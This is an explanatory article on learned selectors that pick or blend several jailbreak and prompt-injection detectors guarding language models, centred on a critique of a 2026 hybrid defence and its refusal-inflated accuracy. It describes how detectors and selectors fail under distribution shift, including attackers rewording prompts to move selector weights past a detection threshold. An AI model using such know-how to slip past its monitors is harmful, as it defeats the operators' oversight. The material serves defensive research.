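# Choosing or blending defences: learned selectors over several attack detectors, and how they fail when inputs change

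## How a selector chooses among defences or blends them

A learned selector is a small trained model that decides, for each input to an AI system, which of several attack detectors to rely on, or how much weight to give each. The detectors guard large language models against two broad types of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on past attacks, some are general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether a text is harmful, and some are statistical tests on the behaviour of the defended model. The reason to combine detectors is that they all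 make mistakes, but not the same ones.

The differences can be large. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 filters from 17 developers. PIGuard, a small classifier built for prompt injections, caught 92.1% of the attacks in two public injection datasets and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the harmless inputs. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 caught about 66%. On jailbreaks the order can reverse: when a harmful question came at the end of a list of harmless questions and answers, PIGuard caught 5.6% of the attempts and GPT-5.2 caught 93.4%. (The prompt for GPT-5.2 asked about harm and did not mention injected instructions, so a more specific prompt might narrow its gap on injections.)

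*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea, that each class of defence probably has a "distinct error distribution". Two of the single detectors in its comparison fit this idea well. ProtectAI v1, a prompt injection classifier, flagged 40.8% of the injections in one dataset but only 0.6% of the jailbreaks in another. NeMoGuard, a jailbreak detector, flagged 21.3% of the same injections and 85.6% of the jailbreaks.

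A detector can seem strong on one kind of attack only because it also flags harmless requests of that kind. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard caught 90% of harmful requests drawn as ASCII art (large letters built out of keyboard characters), while GPT-5.2 caught 12%. But PIGuard also flagged 88% of harmless requests drawn the same way. It was in effect detecting ASCII art rather than harm, so a selector would gain almost nothing by sending ASCII art to it.

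Detectors can be combined without any learning. An operator can raise an alarm whenever any detector fires, or only when most do. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both rules with five text detectors on injections aimed at web agents, which are language-model programs that browse and act on websites. The best single detector caught 27.7% of the malicious texts, and the any-detector rule caught 30.8%. On malicious emails and messages the gain was bigger, from 54.8% to 71.0%. However, the any-detector rule produced nearly as many false alarms as the individual detectors' totals added together, because different detectors flagged different harmless texts. A majority vote removed the false alarms but cut detection to 5.9%.

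A low false-alarm rate per text can also mean a high rate per page. The any-detector rule flagged 2.5% of harmless user comments and issue reports. An average page has 6.7 such texts, so Liu and colleagues estimate that about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm, assuming independent errors. A learned selector is meant to keep the wider coverage without accumulating every detector's false alarms, by giving weight to each detector mainly on the kinds of input where it has performed well.

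### The two combination rules

A *selector* is a learned component that picks or weights detectors, defences or models for each input. The components it chooses among are called *experts*, and papers also call the selector a gate, a gating network or a router. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, use the gate to distinguish a mixture of experts from an ensemble. An ensemble merges its members' outputs by a fixed rule, such as a mean or a vote, while the trained gate in a mixture of experts can change the weights from one input to the next.

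A selector works from *signals*, numbers computed from an input or from an expert's response to it. Signals include the word count, an expert's confidence, a geometric property of a model's internal representation of the text, and the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are and is high when the model is undecided. The selector turns the signals into one score per expert, sₖ for expert k. Expert k also assigns a probability pₖ that the input is an attack.

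*Hard selection* commits to the expert with the highest score and ignores the rest:

output = pₘ, where m is the expert with the largest sₘ

*Soft aggregation* turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, usually with the softmax function, and adds up the weighted outputs:

wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Abouzaid and colleagues built one selector of each kind over the same three experts. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) also use "hard" for a gate that picks a small subset of experts and weights only those. A designer can set the weights without a softmax, by computing the probability that an input belongs to each expert's domain.

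Learned blending of detectors predates today's language models. In *Anomaly Detection by Recombining Gated Unsupervised Experts*, Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2020) trained several expert networks, each on a different part of the normal data, such as traffic from one network protocol or one day's recordings. Another network scored how abnormal each expert's internal activity looked, and a softmax gate combined those scores into a weighted sum.

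Hard selection can save computation, since only the chosen expert has to run. The saving disappears when the selector's signals come from the experts' responses, because then every expert must run before the selector can choose.

### Training for cooperation or for specialisation

The distinction between blending and choosing goes back to the paper that introduced mixtures of experts. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to train several networks so that each would handle its own part of a task. They found that the result depended heavily on which error the training minimised. With d for the correct output, oₖ for the output of expert k and wₖ for its weight, the two candidates are, for a single number:

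error of the blend = (d − Σₖ wₖ oₖ)²

weighted average of the experts' errors = Σₖ wₖ (d − oₖ)²

Minimising the error of the blend trains each expert to correct the error left by the others. *Mixtures of Experts*, lecture notes by Hinton, a co-author of the 1991 paper, shows how this can make an expert less accurate. Suppose the correct output is 1, one expert gives 0.9, the other gives 1.5, and the weights are equal. The blend is 1.2, which is too high, so training pushes both outputs down. This moves the first expert further from the correct answer to offset the second expert's error. Jacobs and colleagues call this cooperation, and it tends to produce systems that use many experts for every case.

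Minimising the weighted average of the errors trains each expert separately against the correct output, so the expert at 0.9 now moves up towards 1. At the same time, the selector learns to shift weight on each case from experts whose error is above the weighted average to those whose error is below it. Each expert therefore gets more of the training on the cases it handles well, and specialises. In their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic variant of this objective because it makes the best-fitting expert adapt fastest early in training.

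In their small test, networks learned to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two frequency measurements per sound. The mixtures reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the data. Each mixture had four or eight experts, and in every run all but two or three of them ended up with weights of effectively zero.

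In that experiment, the training objective assumed that the selector picks a single expert at random according to the weights, but at evaluation the system blended the experts' probabilities. Designers of defences can therefore decide how to train a selector separately from how to combine the outputs.

The training objective affects whether a selector chooses one detector or blends several. Designers of defences often start with finished detectors and train only the selector. The weighted average of the detectors' errors is then a linear function of the weights, so it is lowest when all the weight is on one detector (ties aside). Training on this average therefore pushes even a softmax selector towards hard selection. The error of the blended output can instead be lowest at mixed weights, for instance when one detector tends to score too high and another too low.

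### Three detectors and a small drift

Meymani and Razavi-Far chose soft weights for their defence, a set of nine image classifiers, arguing that soft weights avoid the brittle decision boundaries of hard routing. Their results cannot settle whether this is right, because the hard-routing systems they compare against were also trained differently.

Take one attack and three detectors, which give it attack probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.30. Detector 1 has recognised it and the other two have not. The selector assigns weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Hard selection outputs 0.95. The blend is

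0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.595

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, both rules catch the attack, though the blend does so with much less to spare.

If the weights drift to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, perhaps because the attacker has reworded the prompt in a way that changes the signals but not the detectors' outputs, detector 2 has the largest weight. The hard-selection score then falls from 0.95 to 0.20, and the blended score falls to 0.4825. Both rules now miss the attack at a threshold of 0.5. The blend would catch it at a threshold of 0.4, while hard selection would need a threshold of 0.20 or lower.

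If weight moves gradually from detector 1 to detector 2 between those two points, with the third weight fixed at 0.20, the hard-selection score stays at 0.95 until the two weights meet at 0.40 each, then drops by 0.75 in a single step. The blended score falls by only 0.0075 for each 0.01 of weight moved. It is 0.52 when the weights meet, still above the original threshold of 0.5, and falls below that threshold when detector 1's weight reaches about 0.37. Soft weights help modestly here because the blend tolerates a slightly larger shift in weight before it misses the attack, and its score is then only just below the threshold.

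The lower threshold can also preserve a false alarm. Suppose the same three outputs came from a harmless prompt that detector 1 wrongly flagged. The drift would then lead hard selection to the right answer, while the blend with a threshold of 0.4 would still flag the prompt. Whether soft weights help depends on which detector is right, and the selector exists because nobody knows that in advance.

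### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

There is one general result in favour of blending. It concerns log loss (also called cross-entropy), which scores a prediction by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The function −ln is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Applied to experts with weights wₖ, where qₖ is the probability that expert k gives to the correct answer, it reads:

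−ln(Σₖ wₖ qₖ) ≤ Σₖ wₖ (−ln qₖ)

The left side is the blend's loss, and the right side is the average loss from picking one expert at random, using the weights as probabilities. So under log loss, the blend's loss is never higher than this average, for any input and any weights. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves the equal-weight case, and *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) gives the argument for convex losses in general.

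The table applies it to the three detectors, once assuming that the input is an attack and once assuming that it is harmless.

| Weights | Input | Loss of hard selection | Loss of the blend | Average loss of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | attack | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | harmless | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | attack | 1.61 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
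| 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | harmless | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

The blend necessarily beats the random pick in every row. Hard selection outperforms the blend by a wide margin when it picks a detector that is right, but it falls even further behind when the detector is wrong.

The guarantee does not cover a good selector, because a good selector does not pick at random. The blend's probability for the correct answer is an average of the experts' probabilities, so it can never exceed the highest of them. A selector that always found the best expert would therefore match or beat every blend. A selector that sometimes errs can still beat a blend if it is right often enough. In a run of attacks like the one above, a hard selector that chooses either detector 1 or, by mistake, detector 2 has a lower log loss than a blend fixed at the original weights only if it chooses detector 1 more than about 70% of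 the time. The threshold changes with the numbers, but the result always depends on how often the selector is right.

Blending also limits the damage from a poor choice of weights. If the selector gives a detector weight wₖ, the blend's loss exceeds that detector's loss by at most ln(1/wₖ), or 0.69 when the weight is one half. Hard selection has no such limit because it can discard the right detector altogether.

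*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) writes the gap between the two sides of the inequality as a weighted sum of log ratios between the blend's probability and each expert's, and *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses the gap as a measure of disagreement. When all experts give the same probability, the gap is zero and blending gains nothing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that more diversity lowers the loss only if the experts' bias and variance stay fixed, and steps that raise diversity often change those too, so seeking out experts that disagree may not help. For example, replacing a decent detector with a random number generator would increase disagreement but make that expert's predictions worse.

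A more practical limit is that operators mostly care about missed attacks and false alarms at a threshold, and a count of misses is not a convex loss. After the drift in the example, the blended score is 0.4825, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the attack every time. Picking one detector at random with the same weights would select detector 1, and catch the attack, 35% of the time, even though the blend has the better log loss.

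### How detectors and selectors go wrong

Much of the published evidence is reported as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Unlike a detection rate, AUROC does not depend on the operator's threshold, so it helps show whether a low detection rate comes from a poorly chosen threshold or from a detector that can't separate attacks from harmless inputs. Liu and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61 for the threshold-based detectors in their web-agent tests, and concluded that a poor choice of threshold did not explain the low detection rates.

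AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a blend also depends on their values. It therefore matters whether the detectors are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 80% of the inputs to which a calibrated detector gives 0.8 are attacks. Suppose detector 1 reported exactly half its usual probability on every input. Its AUROC would not change, but in the example its output would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and the blend under the original weights would fall from 0.595 to about 0.36. Experts that rank inputs well can still make a poor blend if their scales don't match, and one overconfident expert can dominate the sum.

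The selector can add two kinds of error. It can give the highest score to the *wrong expert*, which affects hard selection fully and a blend partly. It can also have *misplaced confidence*, with weights more lopsided or more even than the signals justify. If the weights in the example were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the blend would be 0.21, almost the same as using detector 2 alone. A softmax produces these weights when the selector scores detector 2 about 4.6 higher than each of the others, so blending protects against a wrong choice only while the weights are not too lopsided. Weights that are too even also cause harm. Equal weights would give a blend of 0.483, because the two detectors that missed the attack outweigh the one that caught it.

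Both errors become more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. Liu and colleagues trained a single detector, a simple classifier, on one attack that plants instructions in forum posts and issue reports. It caught 90% of new examples of that attack and none of the other attacks. A selector is also a classifier trained on examples, so it can fail in the same way, in addition to the risks to its experts. An expert can lose its accuracy on a new kind of attack while the selector keeps giving it the same weight. The signals can also change while the experts stay accurate, as in the drift above. In either case, the system may do worse than the best fixed choice, the single expert with the best average record on the training data.

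Schulze and colleagues built a partial remedy into their gate. Besides its outputs for the experts, it has an extra output whose weight pushes the final score directly towards "anomalous". They trained it on random noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, but an attack written in ordinary prose may be harder than noise to tell apart from normal data.

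## A selector over entropy, uncertainty and geometry: how the 2026 hybrid defence is built

Abouzaid and colleagues built their hybrid defence on LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. The hybrid has three experts, which each apply a different defence to the model, and a selector that uses 31 signals about each input.

The system mainly targets attacks that make small changes to a question so that the model answers it wrongly, while a person would still read it the same way. The questions come from four public datasets: FEVER (factual claims to check), HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), CSQA (common sense) and SIQA (everyday social situations). The TextAttack toolkit makes the changes. Some of its recipes add typos or lookalike characters, turning "playing" into "plaaying" or "the" into "th3", and others swap in synonyms, such as "film" for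 "movie". Abouzaid and colleagues also tested the system on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are more complex attacks.

A defence can respond to an altered question by refusing to answer or by answering correctly despite the change. The entropy and uncertainty experts can refuse, but the geometric expert always answers, so it is more like a more robust version of the model than a detector.

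### Entropy of the first token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy defence looks only at the first step of the answer and computes

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If H is above a threshold, the model refuses. Abouzaid and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, between 1.62 and 2.04 on the four question sets. With natural logarithms, a model that splits its probability evenly over k tokens has an entropy of ln k, so these thresholds correspond to between five and eight equally likely first tokens.

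The method comes from *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023), which studied prompts that make a model state a falsehood the attacker has chosen. The attack starts from either a real question or random tokens, then swaps tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make the false answer more likely. One garbled question led Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to answer that Barry Diller founded Apple.

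Vicuna put most of its probability on a single first token for ordinary questions and spread it more widely for attacked prompts. With a threshold of 1.6, the model answered all the ordinary questions and refused 61.5% of the attacks built from real questions and 46.1% of those built from random tokens. These figures are rough because Yao and colleagues chose the threshold by testing a range of values on the same prompts, and their percentages are all consistent with a test of just 26 prompts.

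Entropy should rise when an attack leaves the model undecided about how to begin its answer, but not necessarily when the attack steers it confidently to a wrong one. Abouzaid and colleagues measured the average rise for four TextAttack recipes. Two synonym recipes, TextFooler and PWWS, raised entropy by 0.55 and 0.48. TextBugger, which mixes word and character changes, raised it by 0.30, and plain typos raised it by only 0.12. The two recipes that raised entropy least fooled the undefended model most often on FEVER.

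The thresholds are also high for multiple-choice questions. SIQA questions have three options. If the model's first token is the letter of its chosen option, a model that gives all three equal probability has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, and would still answer. To cross the threshold, it would have to put substantial probability on tokens that are not valid answers. The defence would then catch prompts that divert the model from the task, but not prompts that only make it uncertain which option is right.

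### Training the model to state its certainty

The uncertainty defence fine-tunes the model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed this method to stop models from making up answers to questions beyond their knowledge. It has three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once. Questions that it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
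2. Each question becomes a training text with its correct answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. The model trains on the answer and the statement of certainty, but not on predicting the question.
3. In use, the model first answers. The system then adds the same query and the words "I am", and reads the probabilities of the two possible endings.

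From these, the hybrid defence computes

certainty = p_sure / (p_sure + p_unsure)

The division leaves out the probability of all other words, so it can give the same certainty in very different cases. Probabilities of 0.60 for "sure" and 0.20 for "unsure" give a certainty of 0.75, and so do probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. In the second case, 92% of the probability is on other continuations, so the ratio may mean very little.

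The training texts contain the correct answer even when they end in "I am unsure". The model therefore learns which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, rather than how to recognise a wrong answer after giving one. An attack should lower the model's certainty if it makes a question resemble those in the uncertain set. If the altered question still looks like one the model could answer, the model may get it wrong and still say it is sure.

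How well the skill carries over to new subjects also varies. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on two datasets, measuring how well each model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons on subjects in the training data, but in only four of six on other subjects. In the worst case, LLaMA-7B scored about 3.5 points lower with their method than with ordinary fine-tuning.

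The entropy and uncertainty defences may overlap. To train the uncertainty defence without reference answers, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times, computed the entropy of its answers, and labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This generally worked better than labelling by checking the answers. The hybrid measures entropy differently, from the first token alone, but its entropy and uncertainty signals both depend on the model being undecided. If they usually fail on the same inputs, a selector gains little from having both.

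### Removing the largest component

The geometric defence changes the model's internal representation of the text. The last layer of the model represents each token as a list of d numbers. For a text of n tokens, these lists form a matrix X with n rows and d columns. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits X into a sum of components, each with a direction vᵢ and a singular value σᵢ that gives its size, in order from largest to smallest. The defence removes the first:

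X′ = X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

Here X v₁ gives each token's component along the dominant direction, and the subtraction removes it. The defence then pools the resulting rows into a single vector that represents the whole text.

In a small example, a text has two tokens with vectors (4, −1) and (2, 2). The dominant direction is horizontal (σ₁ ≈ 4.47, σ₂ ≈ 2.24). Removing it leaves (0, −1) and (0, 2). If pooling is a plain average, the text's representation changes from (3, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The defence removes most of what the two tokens had in common and keeps the direction in which they differed.

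*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, and three of its authors also worked on the hybrid. Common words tend to align with the largest component, which gives attackers a predictable direction to exploit. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a more even representation has fewer points where a small change in wording flips the model's answer. The defence should therefore help most against word changes that shift the representation along the largest component, including those that barely alter the model's confidence and entropy.

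In Wang and colleagues' tests, the defence worked well on BERT, a small and older language model. Accuracy on movie reviews altered by TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Removing the component explained only part of the gain. Removal alone gave 10.3% accuracy under attack, and a pooling method called parameter-free self-attention gave 16.1% without removal. Randomness also contributed, since accuracy under attack fell to 24.5% when they replaced their fast randomised approximation of the decomposition with the exact version. They suspect that unpredictable outputs make it harder to search for a successful attack. If so, some of the measured gain comes from hindering the search rather than from a more stable representation.

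There was less reason to expect success on LLaMA-3 8B. Wang and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion parameters. On Qwen2.5, which like LLaMA generates text from left to right, removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did nothing against two other attacks. Removing three components helped against all three attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 2.3 points. They think larger generative models spread the effect of an attack over several components. The hybrid removes just one, yet the geometric model was still the strongest single expert under attack in Abouzaid and colleagues' tests. The geometric method includes fine-tuning the model on the task, which may partly explain this result.

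None of the three defences measures whether a request is harmful. A jailbreak in fluent English could produce a predictable first token, low uncertainty about the answer and ordinary geometry. These signals can help against jailbreaks only to the extent that jailbreaks also produce unusual values.

### The 31 features

The selector receives the following numbers for each input. θ is the dataset's entropy threshold, and h and h′ are the representation before and after the geometric defence removes the largest component.

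| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | 6 | word count; character count; unique words as a share of all words; punctuation density; share of whitespace; share of capitals |
| Entropy | 6 | H; distance from the threshold, \|H − θ\|; a confidence value derived from H; whether H > θ; perplexity; semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs |
| Uncertainty | 7 | confidence in the answer; certainty; the two combined; one minus confidence; a sure/unsure flag; margin from the decision boundary; confidence gap |
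| Geometry | 3 | size of the change, ‖h − h′‖; ratio of lengths, ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖; dominance of the largest component, σ₁ / Σᵢ σᵢ |
| Dataset label | 5 | FEVER; CSQA; SIQA; HotpotQA; OTHER |
| Agreement between experts | 4 | difference in confidence; whether the experts agree; lowest confidence; highest confidence |

The list contains far fewer than 31 independent measurements. Four of the six entropy features can be computed from H and θ alone. One minus confidence carries the same information as confidence, and the sure/unsure flag is a coarser version of the certainty score. Such duplicates can make a small network easier to train, but they don't widen the range of attacks it can recognise.

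In the two-token example, the size of the change is 3, the ratio of lengths is about 0.16 and the dominance is 4.47 / (4.47 + 2.24), or about 0.67. A dominance near 1 means that all the tokens point in nearly the same direction. Dominance also depends on length, because a text of n tokens has at most n singular values, so its dominance can't be lower than 1/n. This minimum is 0.1 for a ten-token question and 0.001 for a thousand-token web page. A long document with no attack in it can therefore look geometrically different from the short questions in the training data. The selector can use the word count to correct for this, but only over the range of lengths it trained on.

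The agreement features compare an entropy-based confidence with an "I am sure" probability, and the two may be calibrated differently. The selector can learn the usual offset between them from its training data, but that offset will be wrong if new inputs shift one and not the other.

Several of these signals require access to the model's internals. An operator using a closed model that returns only text could compute the text statistics but not the geometry or the exact entropy.

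### One network with two endings

Both selectors use the same small neural network, which passes the 31 features through a single hidden layer of 512 units to score each of the three experts. With ordinary bias terms, such a network has about 18,000 parameters, compared with eight billion in the model it helps to defend.

Abouzaid and colleagues' two versions use the scores differently. *ML routing* makes a hard selection (an argmax over the scores), while *LWV fusion* does soft aggregation with softmax weights. Both are learned, although only one has "ML" in its name.

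This comparison is more closely matched than the one by Meymani and Razavi-Far, because the experts, features and network size are all the same. Hard selection saves no computation here, since all three experts must run to produce the signals.

Hard selectors and softmax blends can still differ in how they are trained. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change the argmax, so ordinary gradient training can't learn through it. Designers typically train a hard selector as a classifier instead, with the best expert for each example as the target. They can train softmax weights directly on the error of the blended prediction. Two identical networks with different targets will learn different scores, so comparing them tests the targets as well as the combination rules.

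Either way, the selector matters only when the experts disagree, whether about the answer or about refusing to give one.

### The dataset label

Five of the selector's features encode which dataset a question comes from. This is easy to supply in an experiment, but a deployed system receives questions without a dataset label. Its operator would have to add another classifier to guess the dataset, or label every question OTHER.

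The label also changes what the selector can learn. If the geometric expert does best on FEVER and the uncertainty expert on SIQA, the selector can do well by memorising one expert per dataset, without learning anything about what an attack looks like. That would only slightly refine the best fixed choice, and it would not help with a new dataset.

The label OTHER covers all unfamiliar data, which in the tests by Abouzaid and colleagues included questions about aerospace engineering and climate science, prompt injections and jailbreaks. For the aerospace and climate tests, they trained on the four question sets combined. Unless they also assigned some training examples to OTHER, that feature was zero throughout training. A network can't learn weights for an input that is always zero, so those weights would stay near their random starting values (or shrink towards zero, if the training penalises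 large weights). When OTHER switches to one in a test, it adds an essentially arbitrary amount to the hidden layer, while the four familiar labels are all zero, a combination absent from training. Schulze and colleagues had at least trained their gate's extra output on noise.

Deleting the five labels would not be enough to fix this, because the entropy thresholds also depend on the dataset. The selector receives H, its distance from the threshold and whether it lies above or below, which together determine the threshold exactly. For example, if H is 1.00 and lies 0.62 below the threshold, the threshold is 1.62. The selector can therefore still distinguish any two datasets with different thresholds.

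The thresholds for the attack datasets vary much more than those for the four question sets. Abouzaid and colleagues list 4.60 for SafeGuard, a set of prompt injections, and 2.50 and 0.67 for the jailbreak sets AdvBench and DAN, presumably on the same entropy scale. These correspond to about 99, 12 and 2 equally likely first tokens. A prompt with an entropy of 1 is at most 1.04 below the thresholds for the question sets but 3.60 below the one for SafeGuard, so the selector may receive values well outside its usual training range. An operator also can't choose the right threshold without knowing which kind of attack to expect, which is partly what the defence is meant to find out.

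### The comparison with the unperturbed text

One of the entropy features is the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", which measures how much an attack has changed a text's meaning. The experiment has both versions because TextAttack generated the perturbed inputs from the originals. In use, the defence receives only the version the attacker sends, so it has no original to compare it with.

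The feature could also reveal which questions were attacked. A clean question has no perturbed version, or an identical one, so its shift is naturally zero. Almost any attack on the words produces a positive shift. A selector trained on this feature could learn to use a cautious expert when the shift is positive and an expert that answers readily when it is zero. It would then do well on both clean and attacked questions without learning to detect attacks from the text itself. If the original question is missing, an operator might fill in zero, the value that marked clean inputs during training.

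On a more charitable reading, the defence makes its own perturbed copy of each incoming text, for instance by swapping a few synonyms, and measures how much the meaning changes. A deployed system could do this because it doesn't require the attacker's original text. The phrase "original and perturbed inputs" also fits this reading, though less naturally, since the perturbed inputs in these experiments are the attacks.

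The concern applies most directly to the altered questions. Prompt injections and jailbreaks in the public datasets have no unperturbed counterpart, so the feature must either take a default value for them or be computed from a copy that the defence makes. The same leak could not explain good performance on those datasets, although a default of zero could still make the selector more likely to treat an attack as clean.

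The code would show which reading is correct, but Abouzaid and colleagues redacted the link to it during review. They could also find out by retraining both selectors without this feature. To test the dataset label the same way, they would have to remove the two threshold features along with it.

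## What the hybrid defence's comparison of choosing and blending shows

Abouzaid and colleagues tested their two selectors on nine datasets. Four are the question sets FEVER, HotpotQA, CSQA and SIQA, which they used both as written and altered with four TextAttack recipes. Two more cover subjects absent from the training data. AERO has 80 questions on aerospace engineering, and CPIQA has 2,364 on climate science. The other three contain prompt injections (SafeGuard) and jailbreaks (AdvBench and DAN).

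Their main measure is the attack success rate, which they define as the proportion of attacked inputs that lead to incorrect predictions. The last column of the table gives the best result among the other defences they tested on the same data. One of these, FreeLB, trains a model on inputs whose internal word representations have been slightly disturbed.

| Dataset | Hard selection | Soft aggregation | Best other defence |
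|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, altered | 13.23% | 29.91% | 33.20% (geometric expert) |
| HotpotQA, altered | 10.00% | 23.48% | 25.59% (geometric expert) |
| CSQA, altered | 14.47% | 17.47% | 27.53% (geometric expert) |
| SIQA, altered | 3.86% | 2.75% | 22.87% (geometric expert) |
| AERO, altered | 33.00% | 45.20% | 50.55% (FreeLB) |
| CPIQA, altered | 25.89% | 42.12% | 70.94% (FreeLB) |
| SafeGuard | 9.62% | 8.21% | 59.21% (ProtectAI v1) |
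| AdvBench | 2.69% | 2.50% | 14.42% (NeMoGuard) |
| DAN | 14.31% | 22.28% | 3.56% (NeMoGuard) |

Hard selection has the lower attack success rate on six of the nine datasets, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. Soft aggregation has the lower rate on the other three, by less than 1.5 points each. On AdvBench, one of those three, 13 of the 520 prompts succeeded against soft aggregation and 14 against hard selection. On DAN, hard selection stopped 112 more of the 1,405 jailbreaks than soft aggregation, but NeMoGuard alone stopped more than either.

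The 12-point gap on AERO is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 80 questions. The gap is about ten questions, and two equally good selectors would differ by that much roughly one time in nine if their errors were independent. *AeroEngQA* (2024), which describes the dataset, calls it "low volume" and recommends it for qualitative evaluation.

### Does blending dilute the geometric signal?

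Abouzaid and colleagues think hard selection outperforms averaging because averaging dilutes a strong geometric signal with weaker ones. They expect the advantage to be smaller where the geometric features separate the inputs less clearly.

The results on altered FEVER, HotpotQA and CSQA fit this account. The geometric expert's accuracy was 13, 16 and 2 points above the next-best expert's, and attack success was 17, 13 and 3 points lower with hard selection than with soft aggregation. SIQA does not fit, because soft aggregation did slightly better there even though the geometric expert was again 13 points ahead. However, both selectors refused at least 96% of the altered SIQA questions, which left little room for a difference.

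A bigger problem with the explanation is that the geometric expert never refuses, whereas hard selection refused 81% of the altered FEVER questions and 90% of the altered HotpotQA questions. If the system simply returns the chosen expert's response, it can have chosen the geometric expert for at most 19% of the first set and 10% of the second, so it can't have won by relying mostly on that expert's answers. The geometric features may instead have helped the selector recognise altered questions and pass them to an expert that refuses. Counts of how often the selector chose each expert would test this, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not report them.

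### Counting the refusals

In the question tests, accuracy covers only the questions that a system answers, so a system can raise its accuracy by refusing the hard ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has higher accuracy but correctly answers only about 5% of all questions, against 72% for the second. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

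The next table applies the same arithmetic to the hybrid. Each cell lists the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused, rounded to whole numbers. Abouzaid and colleagues do not report these percentages, but their published figures are enough to calculate them. Multiplying a system's accuracy by the share of questions it answers gives the share of all questions it answers correctly.

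| Questions | Geometric expert alone | Hard selection | Soft aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, clean | 82 / 18 / 0 | 82 / 4 / 14 | 58 / 13 / 29 |
| HotpotQA, clean | 79 / 21 / 0 | 69 / 9 / 22 | 74 / 15 / 12 |
| CSQA, clean | 79 / 21 / 0 | 89 / 11 / 0 | 79 / 10 / 11 |
| SIQA, clean | 80 / 20 / 0 | 91 / 8 / 0 | 82 / 8 / 9 |
| FEVER, altered | 76 / 24 / 0 | 17 / 2 / 81 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| HotpotQA, altered | 76 / 24 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 90 | 18 / 6 / 76 |
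| CSQA, altered | 71 / 29 / 0 | 12 / 2 / 86 | 14 / 2 / 84 |
| SIQA, altered | 76 / 24 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 2 / 0 / 98 |

On clean FEVER, hard selection answered about 81.7% of all questions correctly, almost the same as the geometric expert's 81.65%. Its accuracy is given as 95.10% because that figure leaves out the 14.11% of questions it refused. Hard selection gave fewer wrong answers than the geometric expert because it refused instead, which is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

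On clean HotpotQA, hard selection gave about 11 points fewer correct answers than the geometric expert and 11 points fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice there only if a refusal is less than about half as bad as a wrong answer. Its gains are clearer on clean CSQA and SIQA, where its share of all questions answered correctly was about 11 points higher than the geometric expert's and it refused almost none.

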